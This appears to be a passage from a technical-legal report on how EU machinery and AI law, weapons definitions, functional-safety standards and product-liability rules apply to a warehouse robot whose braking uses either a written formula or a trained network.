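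### A machine that stops being autonomous when it fails

The definition of autonomous mobile machinery requires that the essential safety functions "are ensured", so a machine would lose the label "autonomous" as soon as one of them failed. bidt raises this objection in its glossary and suggests that losing only the label "safe" would be more intuitive.

The objection is right about the wording. If dust covers the scanner and the robot can no longer detect people, then on a literal reading it is no longer autonomous mobile machinery, even though nobody has taken over its steering. The special duties would then lapse when they matter most.

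The practical damage is probably small, because a manufacturer must show before selling the robot that it complies as designed. A scanner that gets dirty in the third year doesn't undo that assessment. A robot whose design never ensured the safety function is a bigger problem, because its manufacturer could argue that the rules for autonomous machinery never covered it. A court would have little reason to accept this argument, but a better definition would avoid it.

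The UK act avoids the problem by defining the two properties separately. It defines "autonomously" only by who controls and monitors the vehicle. To count as self-driving, the vehicle must also be able to travel that way "safely and legally". A car that drives itself dangerously with nobody monitoring it is travelling autonomously but does not count as self-driving.

### What "self-evolving behaviour" covers

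The difference between the formula and the network also matters under Annex I of the Machinery Regulation, which lists machines and components whose manufacturers must follow special procedures to show compliance. Part A of the list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It also includes machines with such systems built in, though only the built-in system needs the special procedure.

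For any product in Part A, the manufacturer has to involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The European Parliament's summary of the regulation also describes third-party assessment as compulsory for all six categories in this part. The notified body can examine a sample of the product, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check each unit. If a machine is not listed anywhere in Annex I, the manufacturer assesses it without a notified body.

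A brake that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly belongs in Part A, and the formula does not. A network that engineers trained in the factory and then left unchanged is hard to classify, because the European Union never defines "self-evolving".

The ordinary meaning of the word favours leaving the fixed network out, since its behaviour no longer evolves. This reading is supported by the regulation's general principles, under which manufacturers must consider hazards that may arise during the machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour. A fixed network has no such evolution. But the purpose of the list favours including it. A category that presents a serious risk belongs in Part A if, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or the methods for assessing the risk of a new technology are uncertain. Both conditions can apply to a trained brake whether or not it continues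 to learn.

The narrower reading fits the words better, but a manufacturer shouldn't launch a product relying on it alone. Asking a notified body before the design is final costs much less than discovering after the launch that the brake needed an assessment.

The assessment route is different if you buy the detection system from a supplier. Part B of Annex I lists logic units that ensure safety functions and protective devices that detect people. Manufacturers may assess these products without a notified body only if they follow harmonised standards, or equivalent EU specifications, that are specific to the device and cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, reports that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the regulation. A supplier of a camera with a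 fixed person-detecting network will therefore probably need a notified body, even on the narrower reading of "self-evolving".

The regulation adds technical limits for safety functions that do evolve. The control system must not let the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. A robot that changed its own domain of use, as ISO/IEC 22989 requires of an autonomous system, would break the first rule.

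### Whether the brake is an AI system

The AI Act draws the line differently, by whether a system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The act's preamble excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", and the Commission's non-binding guidelines repeat this exclusion. The braking formula is such a rule. The trained network is an AI system even if it never changes after release, because under the definition a system "may" adapt after deployment but doesn't have to.

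This comes close to the specification test, but the two differ on planners. A program that searches for a path around four pallets uses hand-written methods, so under the specification test it counts as written rules. The preamble, however, counts some logic-based and knowledge-based approaches as AI. The guidelines exclude traditional heuristics, such as a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by a fixed method. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, contains a list of AI types for assessment bodies with an entry for systems "based on search and optimisation". The AI Act may therefore be relevant to a manufacturer with a hand-written planner.

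Classifying a brake as an AI system has few consequences unless the system is also high-risk. Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, AI in a product is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or itself such a product, and those laws must require a third-party assessment. If the Machinery Regulation's term "self-evolving" covers the fixed network, the manufacturer needs a notified body and the network is high-risk. If not, and no other rule requires a third-party assessment, it is an ordinary AI system.

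The two laws also define "safety component" differently. In the Machinery Regulation, it is a part sold separately, so a braking network built into the robot doesn't qualify. The AI Act has no such condition. Since the 2026 amendments, it covers any component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and any component whose failure endangers them. According to the preamble to the amendments, software intended solely for convenience, efficiency or performance does not fulfil a safety function. A learned route planner that only shortens journeys would therefore not meet the first half of the definition, nor the second if a separate brake keeps people safe when the planner makes a mistake.

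### The 2026 amendments for machinery

The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. Before them, a manufacturer of a machine with a high-risk AI brake would have had to meet the technical requirements of both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The amendments moved machinery to a different section of the AI Act's first annex, where only a few of the act's provisions apply directly. The rule that classifies a system as high-risk applies directly, but the detailed requirements for such systems do not.

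The Commission must bring those requirements back through the Machinery Regulation by adding rules that reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The new rules must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own high-risk rules start to apply to AI in products. Until standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use those developed for the AI Act to show that they comply.

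EUROGIP concludes that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the whole machine. It adds that the actual effect depends on what the Commission writes. A company now designing a robot for sale in 2029 knows which law will contain the rules, but not yet what they will require.

The table shows the result for three versions of the robot's built-in brake, assuming that Article 6(1) applies in its 2024 wording.

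| | Written formula | Network fixed at release | Network that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous mobile machinery** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Self-evolving safety function** | No | Unclear, probably not on the wording | Yes |
| **Who assesses the brake** | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, or a notified body on the wider reading | A notified body |
| **AI system under the AI Act** | No | Yes | Yes |
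| **High-risk AI system** | No | Only on the wider reading | Yes |
| **Extra limits on behaviour and records** | None | Only on the wider reading | Yes |

Some duties are the same in every column. The robot must be able to show which safety software it is running. This would have helped at Knight Capital, where one of eight servers had the wrong code. A log must keep a record of each version of the safety software uploaded after the sale for five years after the upload. Neither the robot nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase.

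Under the European Union's rules, a customer can also legally become a manufacturer by making a "substantial modification" that the original manufacturer did not plan. The change must create a new hazard or increase a risk, and it must require certain additional protective measures. If a warehouse operator retrains the network so that the robot drives faster, and the robot then needs a new protective device that requires changes to its safety controls, the operator takes on the manufacturer's duties for that robot. Retraining that neither creates a new hazard nor increases a risk doesn't have this effect.

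### How a definition can decide a debate about weapons

Machinery law has binding text, but no treaty defines an autonomous weapon, and governments and scholars still disagree about what the term means. In an initial draft of *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) compare the main proposed definitions and examine how each affects the argument that follows.

The US Department of Defense defines autonomous weapons broadly. A weapon system is autonomous if, "once activated", it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if a person is supervising and could override it. This is a weak form of the human-control test, because the only criterion is whether the weapon can proceed without a person. The definition covers weapons that have existed for decades, including missile interceptors, missiles that home in on radar signals, and landmines,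 so a proposed ban on all autonomous weapons would, under this definition, affect equipment that armies already own.

In a 2017 document, the UK Ministry of Defence used a much stricter definition, which required a system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The document also stated that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. This statement committed the ministry to very little, since weapons that chose their own targets could fail to meet the definition. In 2022 the ministry replaced the document with one that uses a somewhat less strict definition and says that the UK has no armed autonomous aircraft systems.

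Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed a longer definition in 2022. They define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to reach a goal in a changing environment, without another agent's direct intervention. It "may also be endowed with some abilities for changing its own transition rules". To meet the definition, it must also be deployed to exert physical force and be able to identify, select or attack a target by itself.

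A system's internal state is the information it currently stores, such as whether somebody has opened a door since the last reset. Its transition rules determine how it moves from one state to the next. A system that changes its transition rules is changing its own program, as a robot does when it keeps learning while it operates.

### Why learning in operation may prejudge legality

Lundgren and Wood object that a definition which requires learning in operation makes every autonomous weapon illegal before anyone has debated the question. International law obliges states to check, before they adopt a new weapon, whether its use would be prohibited. It also forbids attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, or whose effects nobody can limit. If a weapon can rewrite its program in the field, tests of the original program are poor evidence of what it will do later.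 They conclude that such weapons almost certainly cannot pass the necessary checks, so the definition would leave only a ban to discuss.

The reasoning is good, but it applies less well to Taddeo and Blanchard's definition than Lundgren and Wood suggest. In the wording they quote, a weapon must be able to change its internal states but only "may" be able to change its rules. Ordinary machines change state too. A packing-line controller does so whenever it records that a door has opened, and engineers can still test it. The objection works against a definition that requires learning during operation, but this one doesn't require it.

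They are also too certain that learning in operation would always be unlawful. A designer might restrict it to a narrow task, such as adjusting to a worn motor, and test the whole permitted range beforehand. The Machinery Regulation takes this approach to civilian machines, allowing self-evolving safety functions within fixed limits and under outside assessment. Weapons may justify stricter rules, but that is a matter for debate. The regulation also has separate terms for autonomous and self-evolving machines, so calling a robot autonomous doesn't imply that it learns.

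Lundgren and Wood use such cases to draw up criteria for a good basic definition. It should be as accurate as possible while still being useful, and both scientists and other people affected should be able to accept it. It should not prejudge later arguments. It should be "time-neutral", meaning that it isn't designed to ensure that the thing does or doesn't exist yet. They complain that the British wording of 2017 fails this criterion. A definition should also be "use-neutral", so that it doesn't tie a technology to one purpose, such as attacking people.

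The US definition does better on these criteria, but Lundgren and Wood still find faults in it. Read literally, it could include a trained attack dog or even a soldier. It might also include a chatbot that picks out foreign citizens online and sends them propaganda, if "engage" includes talking. But it would exclude a weapon that is temporarily broken, because the weapon must be able to select and engage targets. This is the same objection that bidt makes to the Machinery Regulation.

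### A base definition with modules

Their own proposal starts by defining an autonomous weapon system as a machine-based weapon system that, "if properly functioning", can identify, select and engage targets once activated, without human input at the time. "Machine-based" excludes dogs and soldiers, and "if properly functioning" means that a broken weapon still meets the definition. Adding the same condition would fix the definition of autonomous mobile machinery.

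The base definition is deliberately broad, and users add modules to suit their purpose. One module states the level of autonomy and whether the system can change its own program. Another lists the functions the system performs without a person, since a weapon that tracks a target a human has chosen raises fewer concerns than one that finds its own. Others cover whether designers intended the weapon to kill, whether it attacks people or only objects, whether it can move, and whether it operates in a swarm. A treaty could then ban one combination, such as weapons that learn in operation and target people, without settling what "autonomous" means in general.

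This is a sensible way to write rules, but it leaves part of the disagreement unresolved. The module for the level of autonomy contains only a placeholder, "level n", so somebody still has to choose the scale. Lundgren and Wood refer to Antsaklis's method, whose numbers depend heavily on how the user weights goals and uncertainties. A module that states whether the program can change after release would be easier to check.

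They also offer a base definition for autonomous systems in general, which can include both versions of the warehouse robot. With modules added for the robot's brake, the definition might read "a machine-based system that, if properly functioning, stops for people in the aisles without human input, using a network that does not change after release". This is longer than "autonomous robot", but a manufacturer and a notified body would be unlikely to misunderstand each other when using it.

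### The UN expert group's wording

A United Nations group of government experts has worked on lethal autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to Lundgren and Wood, the definition in the group's report on its 2024 to 2026 sessions largely follows the American one and covers weapons "capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target with fatal results without an operator intervening. They say the wording was agreed at the group's meetings but is not yet universally accepted.

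The quoted part doesn't require the weapon to understand its orders or to learn. A weapon that follows written rules can qualify as easily as one with a trained network, so a state could not escape the definition by avoiding machine learning. Lundgren and Wood consider the definition too broad because many systems that attack only objects are still "capable of" causing deaths, for example when debris from an intercepted missile falls on a town. They would restrict the word "lethal" to weapons designed to kill.

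The wording does not bind states. The convention's Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for November 2026, could respond to the group's report by beginning treaty negotiations or extending the talks, or it could fail to agree. Until states adopt a text, anyone assessing a weapon has to apply the definition used by the government that will buy or use it.

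## Choosing the safety argument and assigning responsibility

Whatever the law calls the warehouse robot, its manufacturer needs a reason to believe the brake is safe enough. If the brake follows the formula, the manufacturer can argue that the specification is sound and that the software implements it. Nobody wrote a detailed specification for the trained network, so a manufacturer that uses the network needs a different argument. The human-control test matters less for the choice of safety argument, but it affects who is responsible for an accident.

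### The argument for written behaviour

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control and protection systems working correctly. Its basic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. According to *AI at work* (2021), the main standards for machine control systems, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849, derive from IEC 61508.

Adler and Klaes describe how engineers first try to design a hazard away, then add protective devices, and rely on warnings to the user only for the risk that remains. Limiting the warehouse robot to 1 metre per second instead of 2 would be an example of safe design. With the earlier figures for the braking formula, the robot would need 0.6 metres to stop instead of 1.9, but its journeys would take twice as long. A manufacturer that wants the higher speed has to rely more on the brake.

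The engineers then assess what could happen if the brake failed and use the risk to give this function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. The level determines which measures against faults the developers apply at each step, though the tables in IEC 61508 allow several combinations of measures for the same level. Carmakers use a similar scheme, ISO 26262. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that a hazard's grade passes to the safety goal that addresses it, then to every requirement that engineers derive from that goal. For each grade, the standard marks a method as highly recommended, recommended, or neither recommended nor discouraged.

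Some failures are random, such as a relay that sticks after years of use. Software doesn't wear out, so IEC 61508 treats every software fault as systematic. A systematic failure has a definite cause and goes away only if somebody changes the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or something similar.

With the braking formula, engineers can trace each requirement to the code. The requirement "The robot stops before it touches a standing person" leads to the formula for the braking point, then the line of code that calculates it, and then a test of that line. If a programmer types 0.03 seconds for the reaction time instead of 0.3, a robot moving at 2 metres per second brakes 1.89 metres from the person but needs 1.93 metres to stop. A reviewer can find the fault by comparing the code with the specification, without driving the robot.

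Tracing doesn't find a mistake in the specification itself, such as the deceleration that holds only on dry floors. So the manufacturer also has to justify the specification, which an engineer can check against the physics of braking.

### Four problems with autonomous systems

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) describes functions built with AI as "less specification-driven" than other software and more dependent on data. A reviewer therefore can't check the braking network against anything as detailed as the formula. Adler and Klaes describe four problems with applying the usual method to such systems.

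The first is hidden assumptions. A traditional protective function simply stops the robot when something is in the way. A more capable robot might steer around a person, which keeps the goods moving but works only if the robot correctly judges where the person is heading and what may be behind a shelf. These judgements depend on assumptions about the warehouse, and engineers find it hard to identify every assumption. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat. Its makers assume that enough heat gets through the workers' clothes, so the camera might miss somebody in an insulated jacket from the cold store.

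Engineers may also fail to foresee a situation. The robot then does what they specified and is still dangerous. For example, a robot in an open work yard may meet cyclists. If its engineers thought only of pedestrians, it may dodge too slowly for a bicycle.

Both problems can occur without a learned model. A hand-written planner that steers around people depends on similar assumptions and may encounter the same cyclist. The goal test is a better indicator of these problems than the specification test, because the problems grow with the variety of situations the machine has to handle.

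The remaining two problems concern the learned software. The tables in IEC 61508 list measures for programmed software, but not for labelling data or training models. A standards committee could write new tables for these steps. The new measures for a given SIL would have to be as effective as the old ones, but nobody has stated how effective the old ones are. IEC 61508 sets a target failure probability for each SIL, but engineers apply it only to random hardware faults. The last problem is that learned models make too many errors to meet such targets.

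### Classifier errors and the SIL 4 target

In 2022, Adler and Klaes put the error rate of learned models on common classification tasks at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, even after developers had taken many of the usual precautions. The target for a SIL 4 function is between 1 failure in 10,000 demands and 1 in 100,000, where a demand is an occasion when the function is needed. Even the lowest of these error rates is ten times the highest failure rate the target allows.

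The comparison makes the gap look wider than it is for many machines. Each level below SIL 4 allows ten times as many failures as the level above it, so a function that fails once in 1,000 demands is on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Also, if the targets don't apply to software faults, the code for the braking formula doesn't have to meet them either. But its developers can show by review and calculation that the code is right. The network's developers have to rely much more on the measured error rate, so a high rate weakens their argument more.

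How often a brake fails depends on the number of demands as well as the failure rate per demand. If people step in front of the robot 200 times a day (an invented figure), a brake that fails once in 1,000 demands will fail about every five days, and one that fails once in 10,000 will fail about every 50 days.

The range is four years old and shouldn't be taken as the limit of what classifiers can do today. Nobody seems to have published a comparable one since, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains. A manufacturer has to measure the rate for its own task anyway, because recognising a person in a bright, empty aisle is much easier than recognising one half hidden behind a crate.

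Newer guidance starts from what the whole function needs. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, gives the example of a network that recognises stop signs for a self-driving car. The analysis begins with how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. It then uses the car's speed, its brakes and the number of images it needs to set a requirement that the network detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95 per cent of images. The network may miss the sign in 1 image out of 20 because the car has many chances to see it.

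This figure is an example requirement, not a measured error rate. It also needs careful wording, because a network that detected 19 of 20 signs in every image and the twentieth in none would average 95 per cent, yet the car would drive past one stop sign in 20. The developers have to show that the network detects each individual sign often enough.

### An assurance case for the warehouse robot

Adler and Klaes recommend arguing the safety of each system individually instead of looking for tables that fit all of them. An assurance case is a structured argument for a claim, such as that a robot is acceptably safe for a given use, together with the evidence and assumptions the claim depends on. A short assurance case for the robot with the trained brake might support the claim that "the risk to people in the aisles is acceptable at up to 2 metres per second". The contents of the table are invented.

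| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| **Written rules alone would not do the job** | Trials in which a robot with only a scanner and the formula kept stopping for boxes and blocked the aisles | People and boxes will go on sharing the aisles |
| **A person missed by the network is rarely hurt** | Tests of the separate monitor with the network switched off | The scanner can detect a person in any posture |
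| **The developers have made misses as rare as practicable** | Comparison of several networks and sets of training data | The recordings cover the clothing and light in this warehouse |
| **The network misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000** | About 3,000 trials without a miss, using people who don't appear in the training data | The trials resemble normal operation |
| **The robot stops within the calculated distance** | Braking tests with full loads and worn tyres | The floor is dry |

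The first four rows follow the order that Adler and Klaes propose for a learned component. The manufacturer must first show that traditional software could hardly replace the network. If stopping for every box is acceptable in a given warehouse, the argument fails in the first row, and the manufacturer should use the formula. The specification test therefore matters in practice, because a learned model needs a justification that written rules don't.

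The column of assumptions makes the weak points easier to find. A person lying on the floor may be below the scanner's beam, and mopping will eventually leave the aisle wet. Adler and Klaes suggest tracking such assumptions after delivery with measurements they call safety performance indicators. The warehouse could count how often the robot drives on a wet floor or how often the monitor stops it. If the floor is wet every morning, the last row no longer supports the main claim, even if nobody has been hurt.

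An assurance case can also combine the arguments of several companies. A camera supplier might guarantee that its detector works if the image is sharp and the light is above a certain level. The robot's manufacturer then has to show that the lens stays clean and the lamps are bright enough, or make the warehouse operator responsible for meeting those conditions.

At a workshop in 2024, representatives of six British regulatory and assurance bodies expected such a case to state its assumptions, cover fallback modes as well as normal operation, and include evidence from the early stages of design (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, 2025). They also expected the amount of evidence to be in proportion to the complexity of the robot's function. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), which drew on a series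 of American workshops, concluded that an assurance argument is useful only in the context for which its developers made it. A case made for one warehouse may therefore not hold in another.

Adler and Klaes acknowledge that two auditors may read the same case and disagree about whether it is good enough, which is a serious weakness of the method. Researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves, but a review that Adler and Klaes cite found no plausible justification for relying on any of these techniques to decide which critical systems to use. Checklists can also be quicker and cheaper than a case. Few people know enough about both safety engineering and data science to write or audit one, and suppliers may refuse to reveal how their components work.

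These are good reasons to keep the tables for the braking formula, where they work, but weaker reasons to use them for the network. A checklist also contains an argument, that completing its steps will result in a safe product, and this one was written for simple programmed functions. Filling it in for a trained network would not show that the argument still holds.

### How many trials a failure rate needs

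The claim in the fourth row depends on about 3,000 trials without a miss. The number comes from a short calculation. If the network misses a person with probability p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a miss is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The manufacturer wants to rule out a miss rate of p or higher with 95 per cent confidence. It therefore needs enough trials that a network with miss rate p would pass them all at most 5 per cent of the time. Setting the expression to 0.05 and solving for n gives

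n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. The last column of the table assumes that each trial with a real robot takes two minutes.

| Failure probability to rule out | Trials without a failure | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| **1 in 1,000** | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| **1 in 10,000** | 29,956 | 1,000 hours |
| **1 in 100,000** | 299,572 | 10,000 hours |

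A manufacturer can complete the trials in the first row in a few weeks. Those in the last row would take one robot about five years of eight-hour working days. If one failure occurs, the required number of trials rises to about 4.7/p, or roughly 47,000 for a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Retraining the network to correct that failure produces a new network, so strictly speaking the count starts again at zero.

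The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. A recording of one person walking down an aisle may contain 3,000 images, but it is much closer to one trial than to 3,000. Simulation is faster than driving a robot, but the assurance case then needs another row showing that the simulator resembles the warehouse. If engineers can prove a property of a network for all inputs in a range, they don't need trials for it, but they still need evidence for everything the proof doesn't cover.

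### When the detector and the monitor miss the same person

A manufacturer can avoid some of this testing by adding a second safeguard, such as the written monitor. Suppose the network and the monitor each miss 1 person in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person with probability

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or once in a million. Demonstrating this rate directly would take about 3 million trials, whereas 3,000 for each component are enough to support the two individual figures. The result looks like a bargain, but it depends entirely on the word "independent".

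If a share c of each component's misses has a common cause that affects both at once, and the rest are independent, the joint probability is

c · p + ((1 − c) · p)²

With p at 0.001 and c at one tenth, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than 0.000001. The safeguards now fail together about once in 10,000 times, a hundred times as often as before. Even if only 1 per cent of the misses have a common cause, they fail together about once in 91,000 times. The first term is much larger than the second in both cases, so making the two safeguards more reliable helps less than removing what they have in common.

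A shared camera or power supply is easy to find in a diagram, but other common causes of failure are harder to notice. For example, the network may have been trained on few recordings of people lying down, and the scanner's beam may pass above them. Both parts would then miss the same person, even though they use different sensors and software. The regulators at the 2024 workshop wanted tests to demonstrate that the AI and the safety system are independent. For the robot, engineers can collect the cases that the network misses and test the monitor on them. If it catches nearly all of them, that is some evidence of independence. Testing each component separately on easy cases would not provide such evidence.

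The same caution applies to the stop signs. If the car misses a sign behind a branch in one image, it is likely to miss it in the next, so 20 successive images don't give the car 20 independent chances to detect it.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

In 2024, ISO/IEC observed that mature standards for functional safety did not deal with AI, and that some explicitly prohibited it. TR 5469 fills part of the gap but doesn't set binding requirements. It classifies a safety function by the kind of AI technology and how the system uses it. Engineers can apply the existing standards as they are to some technologies, but for others they have to derive suitable properties and acceptance criteria.

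Learning from data does not by itself determine which of these two groups a model belongs to. ISO/IEC explains that where people understand the scientific relationship behind a function, they can have a transparent and sufficiently complete model and show that it meets the existing requirements. This is hard without that understanding. A stopping equation that software recovered from measurements could therefore belong to the easier group, because an engineer recognises the physics in it. This distinction is close to Adler's criterion of whether people captured the causal relationships. ISO/IEC also warns that a system that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

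Cars have separate standards for two kinds of risk. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but don't perceive or understand the situation well enough, as with the formula on a wet floor or a camera facing the sun. When Adler and Klaes wrote in 2022, the forerunner of ISO 21448 was meant for SAE Levels 1 and 2, with a note that higher levels might need additional measures. The current edition covers Levels 1 to 5.

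ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both standards to AI. ISO considers the uses of AI too varied, and the technology too quick to change, for detailed requirements that fit every case, so the document focuses on principles for a "project-specific assurance argument", much as Adler and Klaes had recommended. It also covers safety-relevant AI that is not used to perceive the road, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance.

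| Document | Status | What determines how it applies |
|---|---|---|
| **ISO/IEC TR 5469** | Published January 2024 | The AI technology and how the system uses it |
| **ISO/IEC TS 22440 series** | In preparation | The use of AI in or alongside a safety function |
| **ISO 21448** | Edition of 2022 | Whether safety depends on understanding the surroundings |
| **ISO/PAS 8800** | Published December 2024, marked for revision in February 2026 | The use of AI in a safety-related vehicle system, mainly machine learning |
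| **ISO 8800 series** | Planned | The use of AI, with later parts for particular methods |

The TS 22440 series is to follow TR 5469 and, unlike it, set requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page for the first part, says that engineers should use that part together with the applicable functional safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. For cars, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* is to set general requirements for any AI technology, and work on DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* began in June 2026. A manufacturer that starts a design now may have to revise its safety argument before the product goes on sale.

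None of these documents distinguishes systems mainly by the human's role. A network that keeps a car in its lane falls under ISO/PAS 8800 whether or not a driver is watching. The driver matters earlier, when engineers following ISO 26262 assess a hazard and ask how well a person could still control the situation. If someone can be expected to intervene in time, the requirements for the network may be less strict. An assessor therefore needs the specification test to choose the kind of argument and the human-control test to determine how strong it must be.

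### Who answers for an accident

The human role matters more once somebody has been hurt. Adler's view is that autonomy shifts responsibility from people to the system. This makes sense for the operator, because a person who doesn't have to monitor a machine can't be responsible for what it does at each moment. But he adds in his article for Fraunhofer IESE that nobody can hold a technical system morally responsible.

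The two statements are compatible only if "responsibility" means something different in each. The robot can take over the task of watching for people, but it can't take the blame when it fails, pay compensation or regret anything. Removing the operator's duty to watch therefore leaves open who else is to blame.

bidt answers that question by looking at the decision to release the product. Moral responsibility and liability generally depend on whether somebody acted wilfully, with gross negligence or with ordinary negligence. The developers of a learned system may follow the state of the art as well as they can and still be unable to guarantee how it will react. On bidt's account, the negligence then lies in putting the system on the market without being able to justify why it is dependable enough, and not in how the developers built it.

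This argument is persuasive for a network that was trained carefully but has too little evidence behind it. If the manufacturer had no recordings from wet floors and sold the robot for use on them anyway, someone should have stopped the release. But a team can also be negligent in building the network, for example by labeling pictures of crouching people as boxes because it is in a hurry. The argument applies to written software too, because a company can release it without adequate checks, as Knight Capital did when it put its new code into service.

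The assurance case helps assign responsibility more precisely, because somebody has to keep each assumption true. Adler and Klaes distinguish the claims of a component supplier, a manufacturer and an operating company. In the warehouse, the supplier would be responsible for the detector's stated miss rate, and the manufacturer for the choice of detector and the braking tests. The operator would be responsible for keeping the floor dry, provided the manufacturer had clearly said that the robot needs a dry floor. It would be unfair to blame the operator for an assumption that appears only in the manufacturer's internal files.

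An accident involving several companies is much harder to investigate than a mistake by one driver. bidt mentions proposals to create a new legal identity, the "computer driver", so that courts could, as far as possible, treat liability as they do when a person drives. A court could then ask whether the car drove as carefully as a competent human would have, without first examining its parameters. That would help the victim, but a company or an insurer would still have to pay.

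### The EU's rules on defective products

Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, a manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product causes an injury, even if nobody was negligent. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law.

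A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This definition doesn't mention deviation from a specification, so the specification test doesn't change what counts as a defect. If the robot hits a visitor on a wet floor, the visitor may have a claim whether the brake correctly implemented a bad formula or used a network trained without data from wet floors.

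When courts decide whether a product is defective, they have to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product came onto the market. That defence fails if the defect comes from software or updates under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

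A manufacturer may also escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, although member states can restrict this defence. It would be hard to use for the wet-floor failure, since testing on a wet floor is simple.

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which is harder with a trained network than with a formula that an expert witness can read. The directive reduces this added difficulty. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that a defect or the causal link is likely, the court must presume it unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. Courts can also order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its test records and assurance case, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer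 doesn't comply.
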